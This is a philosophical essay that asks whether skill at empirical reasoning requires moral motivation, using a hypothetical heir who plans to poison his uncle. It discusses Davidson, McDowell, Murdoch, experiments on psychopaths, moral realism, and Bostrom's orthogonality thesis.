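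Davidson thought that we can begin to understand another person only by assuming that they are largely like us. In *Mental Events*, he writes that we look for an interpretation on which someone rarely contradicts himself and is, by our standards, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Someone can have a false belief about a disease only if many of his other beliefs about disease are true, since otherwise we would have no reason to think his beliefs were about disease. Davidson thought the same holds for values, and concluded that creatures who can understand each other must share their main values.

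If those leading values included moral ones, the heir could not understand honest people without being partly moral himself. But Davidson says that fairness, justice and social welfare have no favored role when we work out what people want. He also distinguishes his principle from the moral advice to view others with imaginative sympathy. He says that this advice is optional, and that we can follow it only once we largely understand the other people.

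Lillehammer argues in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* that interpreting other people guarantees agreement with them only on fairly formal values, such as consistency and pursuing one's desires in line with one's beliefs. He notes that communists, liberals and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice, but that this does little to resolve their disagreements about it.

The heir and his uncle have much more than this in common. Both want money, a warm house and a long life. By the heir's standards, his uncle loves the good but also cares about one or two odd things, such as keeping promises to people who could never punish him for breaking them. Davidson's principle allows for such differences as long as the two agree on enough else. The principle is harder to apply to Caligula, whose single aim leaves him few ends in common with anyone. But even he prefers well-fed soldiers and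 accurate reports, if only as means, and we can understand his plans for the blockade.

### Which acts will the cook call disloyal?

In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell argued against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes and not beliefs. He discussed words like "cruel", "cowardly" and "loyal", which seem to describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call the ideas behind these words thick concepts. On the version of non-cognitivism he attacked, someone who calls an act cruel picks out a feature that anybody could notice and adds disapproval of it. McDowell replied that if this were right, an outsider could learn which acts a community would call cruel without trying to understand what people there object to, and he doubted that this is always possible.

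Suppose the cook saw the heir with a bottle, and he wants to know whether she will tell the constable. He knows how she has judged other servants.

| What the servant did | Told a household secret? | The cook's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A footman joked about the uncle's debts at the inn | Yes | Disloyal |
| A maid told her suitor where the silver was | Yes | Disloyal |
| A valet told the doctor that the uncle drank | Yes | Loyal |
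| A steward kept quiet when a tenant cheated the uncle | No | Disloyal |

If the heir remembers only the cases of the footman and the maid, he will think that the cook condemns telling secrets, and he will feel safe. The cases of the valet and the steward show that she cares whether a servant looks after the uncle, so she will probably go straight to the constable. "Looking after the uncle" isn't a neutral description either, because applying it requires some idea of what is good for him.

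In *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, Croom defends McDowell with a similar case. A man who slaps every crying baby in a hospital so he can read in peace shows strength and determination in the face of conflict, but nobody would call him courageous. In *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, Blomberg (2007) thinks McDowell's case against non-cognitivism is weak, partly because it relies on a contestable intuition about what an outsider could learn.

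McDowell's argument does little to support the dependence claim, even if he was right about non-cognitivism. He says that the outsider must try to make sense of the community's admiration, but that "there need be no difficulty about" predicting its judgments without sharing that admiration. Bernard Williams argued similarly in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an observer has to grasp the evaluative point of a concept in imagination, but can do so without holding the values himself.

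Anthropologists routinely come to understand people without sharing their moral concerns. Croom discusses Allan Gibbard's imaginary tribe, the Kumi, who call it "gopa" to kill an outsider in the face of danger, and who glory in such killings. An anthropologist who lived among the Kumi could understand the word well enough to tell which new killings they would call gopa, and still be appalled by every one of them.

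A confidence trickster uses his understanding of other people's moral concerns for gain. He might tell a widow that her late husband left a gambling debt. He chooses her because he expects her to feel bound to pay it, and to be too ashamed of her husband to ask anyone whether the debt is real. He can predict how her conscience will affect her without sharing her moral concerns.

Croom asks for more than McDowell did, holding that a person masters moral concepts through a moral upbringing and by coming to share a moral outlook. The trickster may have needed the upbringing, but he does well enough without sharing the outlook. R. M. Hare imagined a "hard-bitten" person who recognizes the qualities that others esteem as kindness but does not esteem them himself. He can still predict that others will call someone with slightly different qualities kind, because he only has to be confident that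 *they* will esteem her. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes "kind" has a separate descriptive meaning, which McDowell disputes. This is a fair criticism of Hare as a reply to McDowell, but Hare does answer anyone who thinks that we have to esteem kindness ourselves to predict who will be called kind.

### Murdoch's mother-in-law

The philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch thought moral philosophers paid too much attention to choices. According to Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law*, she placed most of moral life in how we attend to particular people from moment to moment. In her best-known example, from the essay "The Idea of Perfection" in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), a mother, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife, D, good-hearted but unpolished and undignified. M always behaves beautifully toward D, so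 nobody can tell what she thinks. Then M reflects that she may be snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple and spontaneous.

Murdoch called what M does "attention", an idea she took from the French philosopher Simone Weil. Literariness' *Analysis of Iris Murdoch's Novels* (2019) quotes her describing it as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". *Iris Murdoch*, a study of her moral thought, explains that she identified goodness with the ability to see people undistorted by our fears, expectations or wishes about them. If seeing people this way takes love, the heir does not see his uncle as he is.

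Murdoch was right that selfish feelings distort beliefs. In her example, a mother-in-law, M, comes to see her daughter-in-law, D, more favorably. M's jealousy might have led her to predict that D would tire of M's son within a year, and she might have corrected this mistake by examining her motives. But much of M's change of mind is about how to regard traits she had already noticed. She could predict that D would laugh loudly at dinner equally well whether she thought the laugh vulgar or spontaneous.

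M could also have judged D accurately if she had not been jealous. A neighbor who cared nothing for either woman might have judged D correctly on first meeting her. Affection can distort beliefs too. An uncle who loves his nephew may think the nephew visits so often out of devotion, while a cook who has never liked the nephew notices that the visits began when he went into debt.

Murdoch could reply that the uncle's fond view isn't a just one, and that someone who really loves a person wants to see him as he is. But even if loving attention is always accurate, the dependence claim requires the converse, that *only* loving attention is accurate.

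The best argument for the converse is that love gives us a reason to keep looking at someone after we have formed a convenient opinion of him. Greed can do this too, and the heir has patiently watched his uncle for a year, but he looks only for what he can use. He knows which cup his uncle prefers and when he gets sleepy, but has never noticed that his uncle is still grieving for an old friend. If Friday is the anniversary of the friend's death, the uncle may not drink his wine, and the heir would not foresee this.

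People who treat others only as means or obstacles probably miss a lot about them, and so make mistakes like this one. But the heir missed his uncle's grief because he had no reason to look for it. If he learned that the grief affected what his uncle drank, he would study it as carefully as he studied the dose.

### Simulation and theory

These replies assume that the heir can represent motives he does not have. Whether that is true depends on how people understand each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) calls this ability mindreading, the capacity to represent, reason about and respond to other people's mental states. Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of it.

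According to the "theory-theory", we apply a theory of how people behave, usually without noticing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* compares this to naive physics, the everyday theory of the physical world that leads us to expect a dropped cup to fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* describes the simulation theory as the theory-theory's main rival. According to the simulation theory, we pretend to have the other person's beliefs and desires, let our own minds work out what to do, and expect her to do the same.

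If the theory-theory is right, the heir is like a physician who knows what a drug does without having taken it. He needs generalizations, for example that servants who have been with a man for twenty years usually report threats against him. He can learn these from watching people, gossip or novels, without having to feel anything. But his generalizations may not cover a new case, and the cook's verdicts show that it is easy to pick the wrong generalization.

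If the simulation theory is right, predicting the cook is harder for him. He imagines that he is the cook and has seen the bottle. In that position he would demand money, so he expects blackmail and puts aside 100 coins, but the cook goes to the constable instead. To avoid this mistake, he also has to imagine caring about his uncle. He might do so by analogy, imagining that he is as anxious to protect a person as he is to protect his inheritance. If he has never felt guilt, the nearest feeling he can draw on may be the fear of being caught. This will often give him the right prediction, but not about someone who confesses to a crime that nobody could have traced to her.

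The uncle makes the opposite mistake. He imagines himself in his nephew's place, finds that he could never poison anyone, and drinks the wine. If we understand people mainly by simulating them, anyone will have trouble understanding people very unlike himself, and good and wicked people may misjudge each other equally badly. The heir is at a disadvantage in his uncle's house because most of the people there are honest. Among thieves, his simulations would probably be more accurate than the cook's.

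Many researchers now think that we understand other people both by simulating them and by using generalizations about them. If so, the heir can rely on generalizations where he simulates badly, though perhaps more slowly and with more mistakes. Experiments can test how well people with little moral feeling take other people's perspectives.

Predicting people, unlike reading a table of doses, seems to require understanding what they care about morally, and often imagining caring about it oneself. We could call this moral understanding or moral imagination. It is weaker than moral motivation, since a trickster may vividly imagine a widow's shame and still take her money.

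A defender of the narrower claim could say that nobody can acquire this understanding without first having moral concerns. Perhaps a child who never minded hurting anyone would never see the point of calling things cruel. If so, every skilled trickster must once have had some sort of conscience. But a trickster who has lost his conscience may still remember how it used to trouble him, just as a musician who goes deaf can still read a score.

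## How well do people with little moral motivation reason?

The heir is imaginary, so we can stipulate that he reasons well, but real people with little conscience might not. Psychologists have tested such people on intelligence, logic, learning and perspective-taking. The results bear mainly on the human reading of the dependence claim, that people without moral motivation in fact reason worse.

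### What a psychopathy score measures

Most of this research concerns psychopaths, whom researchers usually identify using the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. The psychologist Robert Hare designed it for prisoners. A trained rater interviews the prisoner, reads his file, and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items. According to *The Link between Individual Personality Traits and Criminality*, a high score usually means more than 30 of the 40 possible points. Eighteen of the items fall into four groups, called facets.

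| Facet | What the rater looks for | Most points possible |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Glib charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation | 8 |
| Affective | Lack of remorse, shallow feelings, callousness, refusal to accept responsibility | 8 |
| Lifestyle | Impulsiveness, irresponsibility, thrill-seeking, living off others, no realistic long-term goals | 10 |
| Antisocial | Poor self-control, early misbehavior, juvenile crime, many kinds of crime, breaches of parole | 10 |
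| Outside the facets | Promiscuity, many short marriages | 4 |

Only the affective facet comes close to measuring weak moral motivation, and it contributes at most 8 points to the total. In principle, a man who felt deep remorse and cared about his victims could score 0 on that facet and still reach 32. The heir might get all 16 points for manipulation and callousness, but he would get few others if he planned patiently and had never been in trouble before, and no researcher would count him as a psychopath. Such lopsided scores are unusual because the facets tend to go together, but the total still combines a lack of conscience with a history of getting caught.

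The lifestyle facet is also a problem because raters give points for impulsiveness and for having no realistic long-term goals. A finding that high scorers plan badly is therefore partly circular, since signs of poor planning count toward the score.

Remorse also differs from moral motivation, since someone who feels little guilt may still keep promises on principle. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) report in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* that statistical analyses strongly favor treating psychopathy as a continuum rather than a distinct type of person. Kant could therefore say that even the highest scorers have some respect for the moral law.

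### Intelligence

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, thought the psychopath was "usually more clever than the average person" (quoted in *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*). In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) tested this "evil genius" hypothesis against the opposite one, that less intelligent people manipulate others because they cannot get ahead in more respectable ways. Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, intelligence was almost unrelated to psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, with correlations between −.05 and .03.

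O'Boyle and his colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, so their samples probably included few people who would score above 30 on Hare's checklist. Sánchez de Ribera and her colleagues included both groups. They pooled 94 studies of psychopathy and related disorders, with 46,784 people, and found a correlation of −.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would score about one IQ point below average.

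Intelligence had a correlation of .14 with the interpersonal facet and −.16 with the affective facet. Its correlation with a broader factor that combines the two was .01, which hides this difference. The affective correlation is the most relevant to the claim that competence in empirical reasoning requires moral motivation, and it slightly favors that claim. But if scores follow the usual bell curve, people two standard deviations above average on the affective facet would have an average IQ of about 95, and more than a third of them would still score above 100.

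A newer meta-analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, again found almost nothing. Clearer Thinking gives its correlations as −.06 to .08.

However, IQ tests are an imperfect measure of empirical reasoning. Test-takers define words and complete patterns, but they don't have to work out from a run of bad results that a plan has stopped working, which people with high IQs can be poor at.

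### A card problem about cheating

Ermer and Kiehl (2010), in *Psychopaths Are Impaired in Social Exchange and Precautionary Reasoning*, gave prisoners the Wason selection task, a puzzle about conditional rules. In an example from The Economist's *Socially challenging* (2010), the rule is that if you borrow the car, you have to fill the tank with petrol. Each of four cards represents a person, with one side showing whether that person borrowed the car and the other showing whether he or she filled the tank. The task is to work out which cards you have to turn over to find out whether anyone broke the rule.

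| The side you can see | Turn it over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dave did not borrow the car | No | The rule does not apply to him |
| Helen borrowed the car | Yes | She may not have filled the tank |
| Brianne filled the tank | No | She cannot have broken the rule |
| Kirk did not fill the tank | Yes | He may have borrowed the car |

Most people find this fairly easy. They do much worse with a rule that has the same logical form but only describes something, such as "if a person is from California, then that person will be patient". *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* reports that only about 10 percent of people usually choose the right cards in standard descriptive puzzles. People also do well with precautionary rules, such as the rule that anyone who works with tuberculosis patients must wear a surgical mask.

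Ermer and Kiehl tested 67 prisoners, of whom 10 were clearly psychopathic and 30 clearly were not. According to The Economist, all groups solved about a fifth of the descriptive problems. The non-psychopaths solved about 70 percent of the problems about social contracts and precautions, while the psychopaths solved about 40 percent. Prisoners with intermediate scores fell midway between the two groups. Ermer and Kiehl say differences in intelligence, motivation or general antisocial tendency cannot explain the gap.

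The descriptive problems are the closest of the three to testing a belief against evidence, and the psychopaths did as well on them as the other participants. But this is weak evidence of equal ability, because everyone failed four times out of five, which left little room for a less able group to score lower.

The social-contract result somewhat supports the narrower claim, which concerns reasoning about people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Psychopaths Cheat and Take Risks Due to Impaired Social Understanding*, Ermer suggests that psychopaths might not realize when others would react badly to cheating. An heir with this defect might not foresee that the cook would go to the constable.

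The result about precautions is harder to connect with conscience. Someone who wears a mask on a tuberculosis ward protects himself, so even a purely selfish person has reason to understand the rule. If psychopaths do reason badly about precautions, a lack of fear seems a better explanation than a lack of moral concern. The psychopathic group included only ten men, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

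### Learning when to stop

Other experiments test whether people learn from experience what their actions cause, which is much closer to empirical reasoning. Joseph Newman and David Kosson (1986) showed prisoners a series of numbers. Pressing a button won money for some numbers and lost money for others, and the prisoners had to find out which by trial and error. Psychologists call this passive avoidance learning, because the task is to learn when to do nothing. Psychopaths went on pressing for the losing numbers more often than other prisoners did. Yet when they could only lose money, they learned as well as the others.

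Newman, Patterson and Kosson (1987) used a card game in which players win or lose the same small sum on each card and can quit at any time. The chance of losing is 10 percent for the first ten cards, 20 percent for the next ten, and so on until it reaches 100 percent. At one point per card, a player who stops after 50 cards can expect to be 20 points ahead, while one who plays all 100 can expect to be 10 points down. Psychopathic prisoners played longer and lost more money than other prisoners. But the difference disappeared when the game displayed a running record of the results and made everyone wait five seconds before taking another card.

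In a reversal task, a choice that used to win begins to lose. Mitchell et al. (2002) found that psychopaths were worse than other prisoners at changing their choices when this happened, although they were about as good at shifting their attention to a new feature of the stimuli. Budhani, Richell and Blair (2006) found a similar result when the rewards were probabilistic. The psychopaths learned the first pattern of rewards normally and had trouble only when it changed.

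This is the best evidence for the human reading. Someone who keeps taking cards after the odds have turned is failing at what we want from an empirical reasoner. If he does so whenever there is money to win, the failure is more than an occasional lapse. A poisoner with this weakness might keep using the same poison after the coroner had begun testing for it.

It isn't clear that a lack of conscience is the cause, though. *Psychopathy and Decision-Making*, a study of offenders, links risky decisions to the antisocial side of psychopathy, which covers crime and poor self-control. If so, a callous man with good self-control might stop playing as early as anyone else.

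### Seeing what someone else sees

The narrower version of the dependence claim concerns reasoning about other people. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) say in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* that most studies find that psychopaths can predict other people's perspectives. They tested 106 male prisoners to see whether psychopaths also do this without trying.

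The prisoners looked at a picture of a human figure in a room with dots on the walls. Suppose one dot is in front of the figure and one is behind it, so you see two dots and the figure sees one. Most people are slower to say how many dots the figure sees, because their own count interferes. They are also slower to say how many dots *they* see, because the figure's count interferes. Hot Air's *How psychopaths see the world* (2018) explains that psychologists call the first effect egocentric interference and the second altercentric interference.

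Psychopathic prisoners could report what the figure saw when asked, and their own view interfered with this as it usually does (egocentric interference). When they reported their own view, the figure's view interfered much less than usual (altercentric interference). Drayton and her colleagues concluded that psychopaths can take another person's perspective deliberately but do not do so automatically. However, the task may not measure perspective-taking. Santiesteban and colleagues found in 2014 that an arrow pointing at some of the dots slows people down much as a human figure does, although an arrow has no perspective to take. The psychopaths may just have been better at ignoring an irrelevant cue.

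If Drayton and her colleagues are right, real psychopaths resemble the heir, who predicted his uncle well wherever he had a reason to look but never noticed that his uncle was grieving. *Thinking about Others' Minds* describes much the same pattern in boys with conduct problems and callous traits, whose ability to think about other minds is intact but who tend to use it less. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, boys with psychopathic tendencies had deficits specifically in caring about others' feelings. They said they cared less about the feelings of people they might hurt than other boys did, including autistic boys. According to *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, some brain-scan studies find that psychopaths judge other people's feelings as accurately as anyone but show unusual brain activity while they do it.

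So a lack of concern for others seems compatible with predicting them accurately, though people who lack it may have to remember to try.

### Do psychopaths know what is wrong?

A person must understand moral requirements to count as an amoralist. Philosophers long doubted that psychopaths understand them, mainly because of a task that tests whether people can tell moral rules from conventional ones. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three say talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but pulling someone's hair would still be wrong. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. The psychopaths treated all the acts as wrong whatever an authority said.

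This is a strange mistake for people without a conscience, since it makes them sound stricter than everyone else. They may have been trying to impress the experimenter. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) removed this incentive by telling 109 offenders that half of the acts listed were wrong only because of a rule, so calling them all morally wrong would no longer make a good impression. Total psychopathy scores then did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts, but IQ and some parts of the psychopathy checklist did.

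Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) pooled the research on psychopathy and moral judgment and found only small correlations, between .1 and .2. Psychopathy may matter more for some judgments than for others. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathy affects judgments when researchers ask separately about frightening people and injuring them.

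The relevant empirical question is whether psychopaths know what *other people* consider wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which some participants said whether they found an act acceptable themselves, and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others partly in their own standards and partly in how well they understand society's.

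### Patients who knew better

Injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, can ruin a person's life while leaving their intelligence intact. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, an accountant who had a tumor removed from this area at 35. His IQ remained well above average, but he went into business with a disreputable partner, lost his savings, divorced twice, and could take hours to choose a restaurant. In later tests with imaginary problems, he did as well as other people at listing options, predicting their consequences and reasoning about moral dilemmas.

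Damasio and his colleagues designed a card game to capture what had gone wrong in patients like EVR. Two decks pay $100 a card but impose $1,250 in penalties for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card with $250 in penalties for every ten cards, a net gain of $250. Healthy people gradually learn to prefer the profitable decks, while patients like EVR keep choosing from the losing ones. In a 1997 study, three of six patients could explain which decks were bad but still chose from them.

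Those three patients were right about the causes but still chose ineffective means, so they were competent in only one half of empirical reasoning. Their trouble may have been fairly specific. They seem to have had difficulty giving up a choice that had once gone well, as psychopaths do in reversal tasks. The expensive decks start with several wins, and Fellows and Farah (2005) found that patients with this damage chose as well as healthy people when the losses came early.

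Adina Roskies used these patients in 2003 to argue against motivational internalism. They understand moral terms as they did before their injuries, and say sincerely that certain acts are wrong. Yet they often don't act on these judgments, and they don't show the slight sweating that emotionally charged pictures normally cause. Roskies concluded that someone can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and have no motivation to avoid it.

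Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied, fairly, that the tests mostly asked patients about imaginary cases, whereas internalism concerns what people judge that they themselves ought to do here and now. Sweating is also a poor measure of motivation, since people do many things calmly. EVR didn't become cruel or dishonest, and he failed to follow through on decisions about restaurants as much as on decisions about his duties.

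His case is no better as evidence about whether competence in empirical reasoning requires moral motivation. If he kept his moral motivation, something else caused his bad planning. If he lost it, the injury that caused the loss also damaged his ability to make decisions.

### Nichols against Maibom and Kennett

In "How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism" (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that feelings, not reason, explain why people make moral judgments. His argument went roughly like this:

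1. Psychopaths cannot properly distinguish moral rules from conventional ones.
2. If moral judgment came from reason, a defect of reason should explain this failure.
3. But psychopaths reason about as well as other people. Autistic children, who do have difficulty taking other people's perspectives, draw the distinction normally.
4. Psychopaths do respond abnormally to other people's distress.
5. So moral judgment depends on an emotional response to distress.

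Nichols also asked students about a psychopath who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Most said he really understood that it was wrong, which suggests that ordinary people can conceive of an amoralist.

Later work has weakened the first step of Nichols's argument, which relied on Blair's small study. If Aharoni and his colleagues are right, there may be no failure to explain.

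Maibom and Kennett attacked the third step instead. Maibom cited the experiments on attention and punishment as evidence that psychopaths are bad at taking the means to their own ends. She thought people with this defect would also be bad at applying Kant's test of universal law. Kennett drew on Cleckley's descriptions of patients who threw away good jobs and marriages for trivial pleasures. In her view, psychopaths do not see reasons as extending beyond the present moment, so they neglect their own future as they neglect other people. She compared psychopaths with autistic people, many of whom are very conscientious although they find others hard to read. She concluded that morality depends more on a concern to act for reasons than on empathy.

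Psychopaths do about as well as others on abstract tests, as Nichols said, but often manage their lives badly, as Maibom and Kennett said. Their dispute, however, was about whether moral judgment comes from reason. Maibom and Kennett argued that poor practical reason leads people to act immorally, whereas the dependence claim says that anyone without moral motivation reasons poorly. Their argument would support the dependence claim only if poor reasoning were the only reason people lacked moral motivation. A calm and patient swindler who keeps false accounts for ten years seems to be an exception, and psychologists' studies of prisoners will rarely include such people.

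### Doubts about the diagnosis

Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths complained in "Philosophers on Psychopaths" (2017) that philosophers pick the studies that suit their arguments and treat disputed results as settled. Nichols's use of Blair is a good example, and Maibom's use of the experiments on punishment could be criticized for the same reason.

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher who has worked with them, goes further in *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025). He argues that decades of research have failed to confirm the familiar picture of psychopaths as people without conscience or empathy, and that courts and prisons should stop relying on the diagnosis. Psychiatrists have had doubts too. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* notes that, after a long debate, the current American diagnostic manual did not include psychopathy as a separate disorder.

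If Larsen is right, these studies provide little evidence for or against the dependence claim, because high scorers might have normal moral motivation. His criticism applies most to studies that use only total scores and less to those that measure callousness separately, though a rater still has to judge from an interview and a file whether a prisoner feels remorse. Even if the checklist fails to identify people without a conscience, such people may still exist.

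### What causes the deficits?

Suppose that people with weak moral motivation do reason slightly worse. Their weak motivation might be the cause, but there are several other possibilities.

People who plan badly are more likely to end up in prison. Suppose there are 1,000 men without a conscience, half of whom plan well. If 10 percent of the good planners and 40 percent of the bad ones are imprisoned, the prison will hold 50 good planners and 200 bad ones. A psychologist who tested only these prisoners would find that four in five planned badly, although the true figure for all 1,000 men was one in two. Comparing them with other prisoners helps correct for this, because bad planning probably put many of the other prisoners there too.

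Some researchers avoid the problem by recruiting outside prisons. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*, a 2025 study, found that people high in psychopathy were less willing to give up money for others as those others became more distant from them. They also reported far more antisocial behavior than the comparison group. This difference remained when the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so a lack of intelligence was not the main reason for it.

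A bad childhood could weaken both conscience and reasoning. *A meta-analysis of childhood maltreatment in relation to psychopathic traits* (de Ruiter, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) pooled 47 studies with 12,737 people and found a moderate link between psychopathy and physical abuse, emotional abuse and neglect. A neglected child may not learn to trust people or read well. The child could then grow up callous and do badly on an IQ test without either causing the other.

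The influence might also go the other way, with a habit of inattention to other people weakening the conscience. If Drayton and her colleagues are right, a child who doesn't automatically notice what other people see and feel will be reminded less often that he is hurting them, and may care less as a result.

Newman thought that psychopaths have trouble attending to anything besides the goal they are pursuing. Someone like this would miss the rising losses in the card game, and might miss a victim's distress for the same reason. The five-second pause supports his explanation over the dependence claim, because it improved the psychopaths' play and is unlikely to have given them moral motivation.

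## Would a reasoner who knew every fact come to care about morality?

The prisoners in the psychologists' experiments, like everyone else, were ignorant of a great many things. Perhaps their indifference to other people was one more result of ignorance, and a reasoner who knew enough would lose it. Suppose the heir knew every fact, including exactly what his uncle would feel as the ombrine took effect. To show that he would come to care about morality, we would have to defend four claims:

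1. There are moral facts, such as the fact that it is wrong to poison one's uncle for money.
2. Anyone who reasons well enough will discover them.
3. Anyone who discovers them will have some motivation to act on them.
4. This motivation will be strong enough to govern what he does.

Someone who is 70 percent confident of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only about 24 percent confident that all four are true. The dependence claim requires only that a reasoner have some moral motivation, even if greed outweighs it. But this argument could support only the ideal reading of the dependence claim, since ordinary competent reasoners are far from knowing everything.

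### Do moral facts explain anything?

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that there are no such facts. One of his reasons was that a moral fact would have to motivate whoever knew it, and nothing else we know of does this. Many realists answer that moral facts need not motivate anyone, but then someone could know them without being motivated by them.

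Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is and whether we can know it, about 65 percent accepted or leaned toward realism and about 41 percent toward internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably smaller.

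If moral facts help to explain why things happen, someone who investigates causes thoroughly enough should come across them. Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that moral facts explain nothing. When a physicist sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has passed, the best explanation of what she saw includes a proton. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) contrasts this with Harman's case of someone who sees hoodlums burning a cat and thinks "that's wrong!" The person's belief that cruelty to animals is wrong can explain the thought, without our assuming that it really is wrong.

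Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that we should ask what would have happened if the moral facts had been different. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would never have ordered the murder of the Jews, so his depravity seems to help explain the order. In another of Sturgeon's examples, cited by MIT OpenCourseWare, the American movement against slavery would have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad.

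Sturgeon is probably right that Hitler wouldn't have given the order if he hadn't been depraved, but his depravity may not explain why he gave it. Two people who think, feel and act in exactly the same ways can't differ in how depraved they are. A Hitler who wasn't depraved would therefore have had less hatred or less indifference to suffering, and those traits seem enough to explain the order. A defender of Sturgeon can answer that pneumonia kills people even though a chemist could describe everything that happens in a patient's lungs without mentioning the disease.

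Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, complains that nobody has shown that moral facts belong in the best explanation of the world. Sinclair thinks that moral explanations, such as those that cite Hitler's depravity, fit a general pattern in which one property guarantees that a more basic property will cause the effect. A vase's fragility, for example, guarantees that something in its structure will make it break. He infers that moral explanations cannot decide between expressivism, a form of non-cognitivism, and its rivals.

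Even if Sturgeon is right, a reasoner could make all the right predictions without recognizing any moral facts as moral. A forecaster in 1933 who knew how much Hitler hated Jews, how little their suffering troubled him and what he was willing to order could have predicted persecution without using a moral concept. If depravity just consists of traits like these, the forecaster knew about Hitler's depravity without thinking of it as depravity, as someone can know where the water is in a house without knowing that it is H₂O.

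Realists can reply that we know many things that aren't needed to explain what we observe. A superb reasoner would surely know that there is no largest prime number, though no experiment showed it, and realists expect her to learn that suffering is bad in a similar way. But anyone who supposes there is a largest prime can derive a contradiction, whereas nobody seems to have derived one from Caligula's aims. Knowing more about causes might not settle a moral disagreement between two coherent reasoners, like the one that led Smith to give up his early argument.

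### Brink's amoralist

Suppose an heir discovers that poisoning his uncle is wrong. David Brink, a moral realist, argued in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that such a person might still not care. People sometimes ask why they should do what morality requires, and Brink thought we should take this seriously as a question that an amoralist could ask. An amoralist accepts that morality requires something but is wholly indifferent to it. If the strongest form of internalism were true, no such person could exist.

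R. M. Hare had already given internalists a reply. On his view, someone who calls an act wrong but has no inclination to avoid it is using the word in inverted commas, to mean that other people call the act wrong.

Brink answered that an amoralist can regard something as really wrong, not just wrong by convention. Suppose everyone else in the heir's town thinks it is fine to cheat tenants. The heir thinks it over, decides they are mistaken, and goes on cheating his own tenants. When he calls cheating wrong, he can't mean that his neighbors call it wrong, because they don't.

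Michael Smith defended the internalists in *The Moral Problem* by comparing the amoralist to a woman blind from birth. The woman has a device that lets her feel through her skin what color things are, and she applies color words as reliably as anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether she has mastered color concepts, since she has never seen a color. Smith thought an amoralist might similarly apply moral words correctly in every case without making any moral judgments.

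We don't need to settle this dispute, because the dependence claim faces a problem either way. If Brink is right, the heir can know that the poisoning is wrong and not care. If Smith is right, an heir who doesn't care has not really judged that the poisoning is wrong, so he doesn't know that it is. But he could still know every cause and effect, what dying of ombrine feels like, and what everybody calls wrong and why. Internalists can guarantee that moral knowledge motivates people only by making that knowledge harder to acquire, so skill in empirical reasoning may not be enough.

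Many internalists also qualify the claim that moral judgments motivate. As Dung notes, some say only that they motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and the heir may be neither. Others say that stronger motives can outweigh the moral one. If the heir's discovery makes him as reluctant to kill his uncle as he would be to lose 50 coins, and the inheritance is worth 10,000, he will have some moral motivation but still pour the wine.

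### Bostrom on intelligence and final goals

Philosophers have applied the same chain of claims to machines that might one day reason much better than humans. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". On this view, a very intelligent machine could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or making as many paperclips as possible.

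This definition is very close to competence in empirical reasoning. So if Bostrom is right, the dependence claim is false on both its conceptual and its ideal readings. His thesis is also stronger than critics of the dependence claim need. Even if no intelligent being could devote itself to paperclips, one that cared only about its own comfort would refute the conceptual reading.

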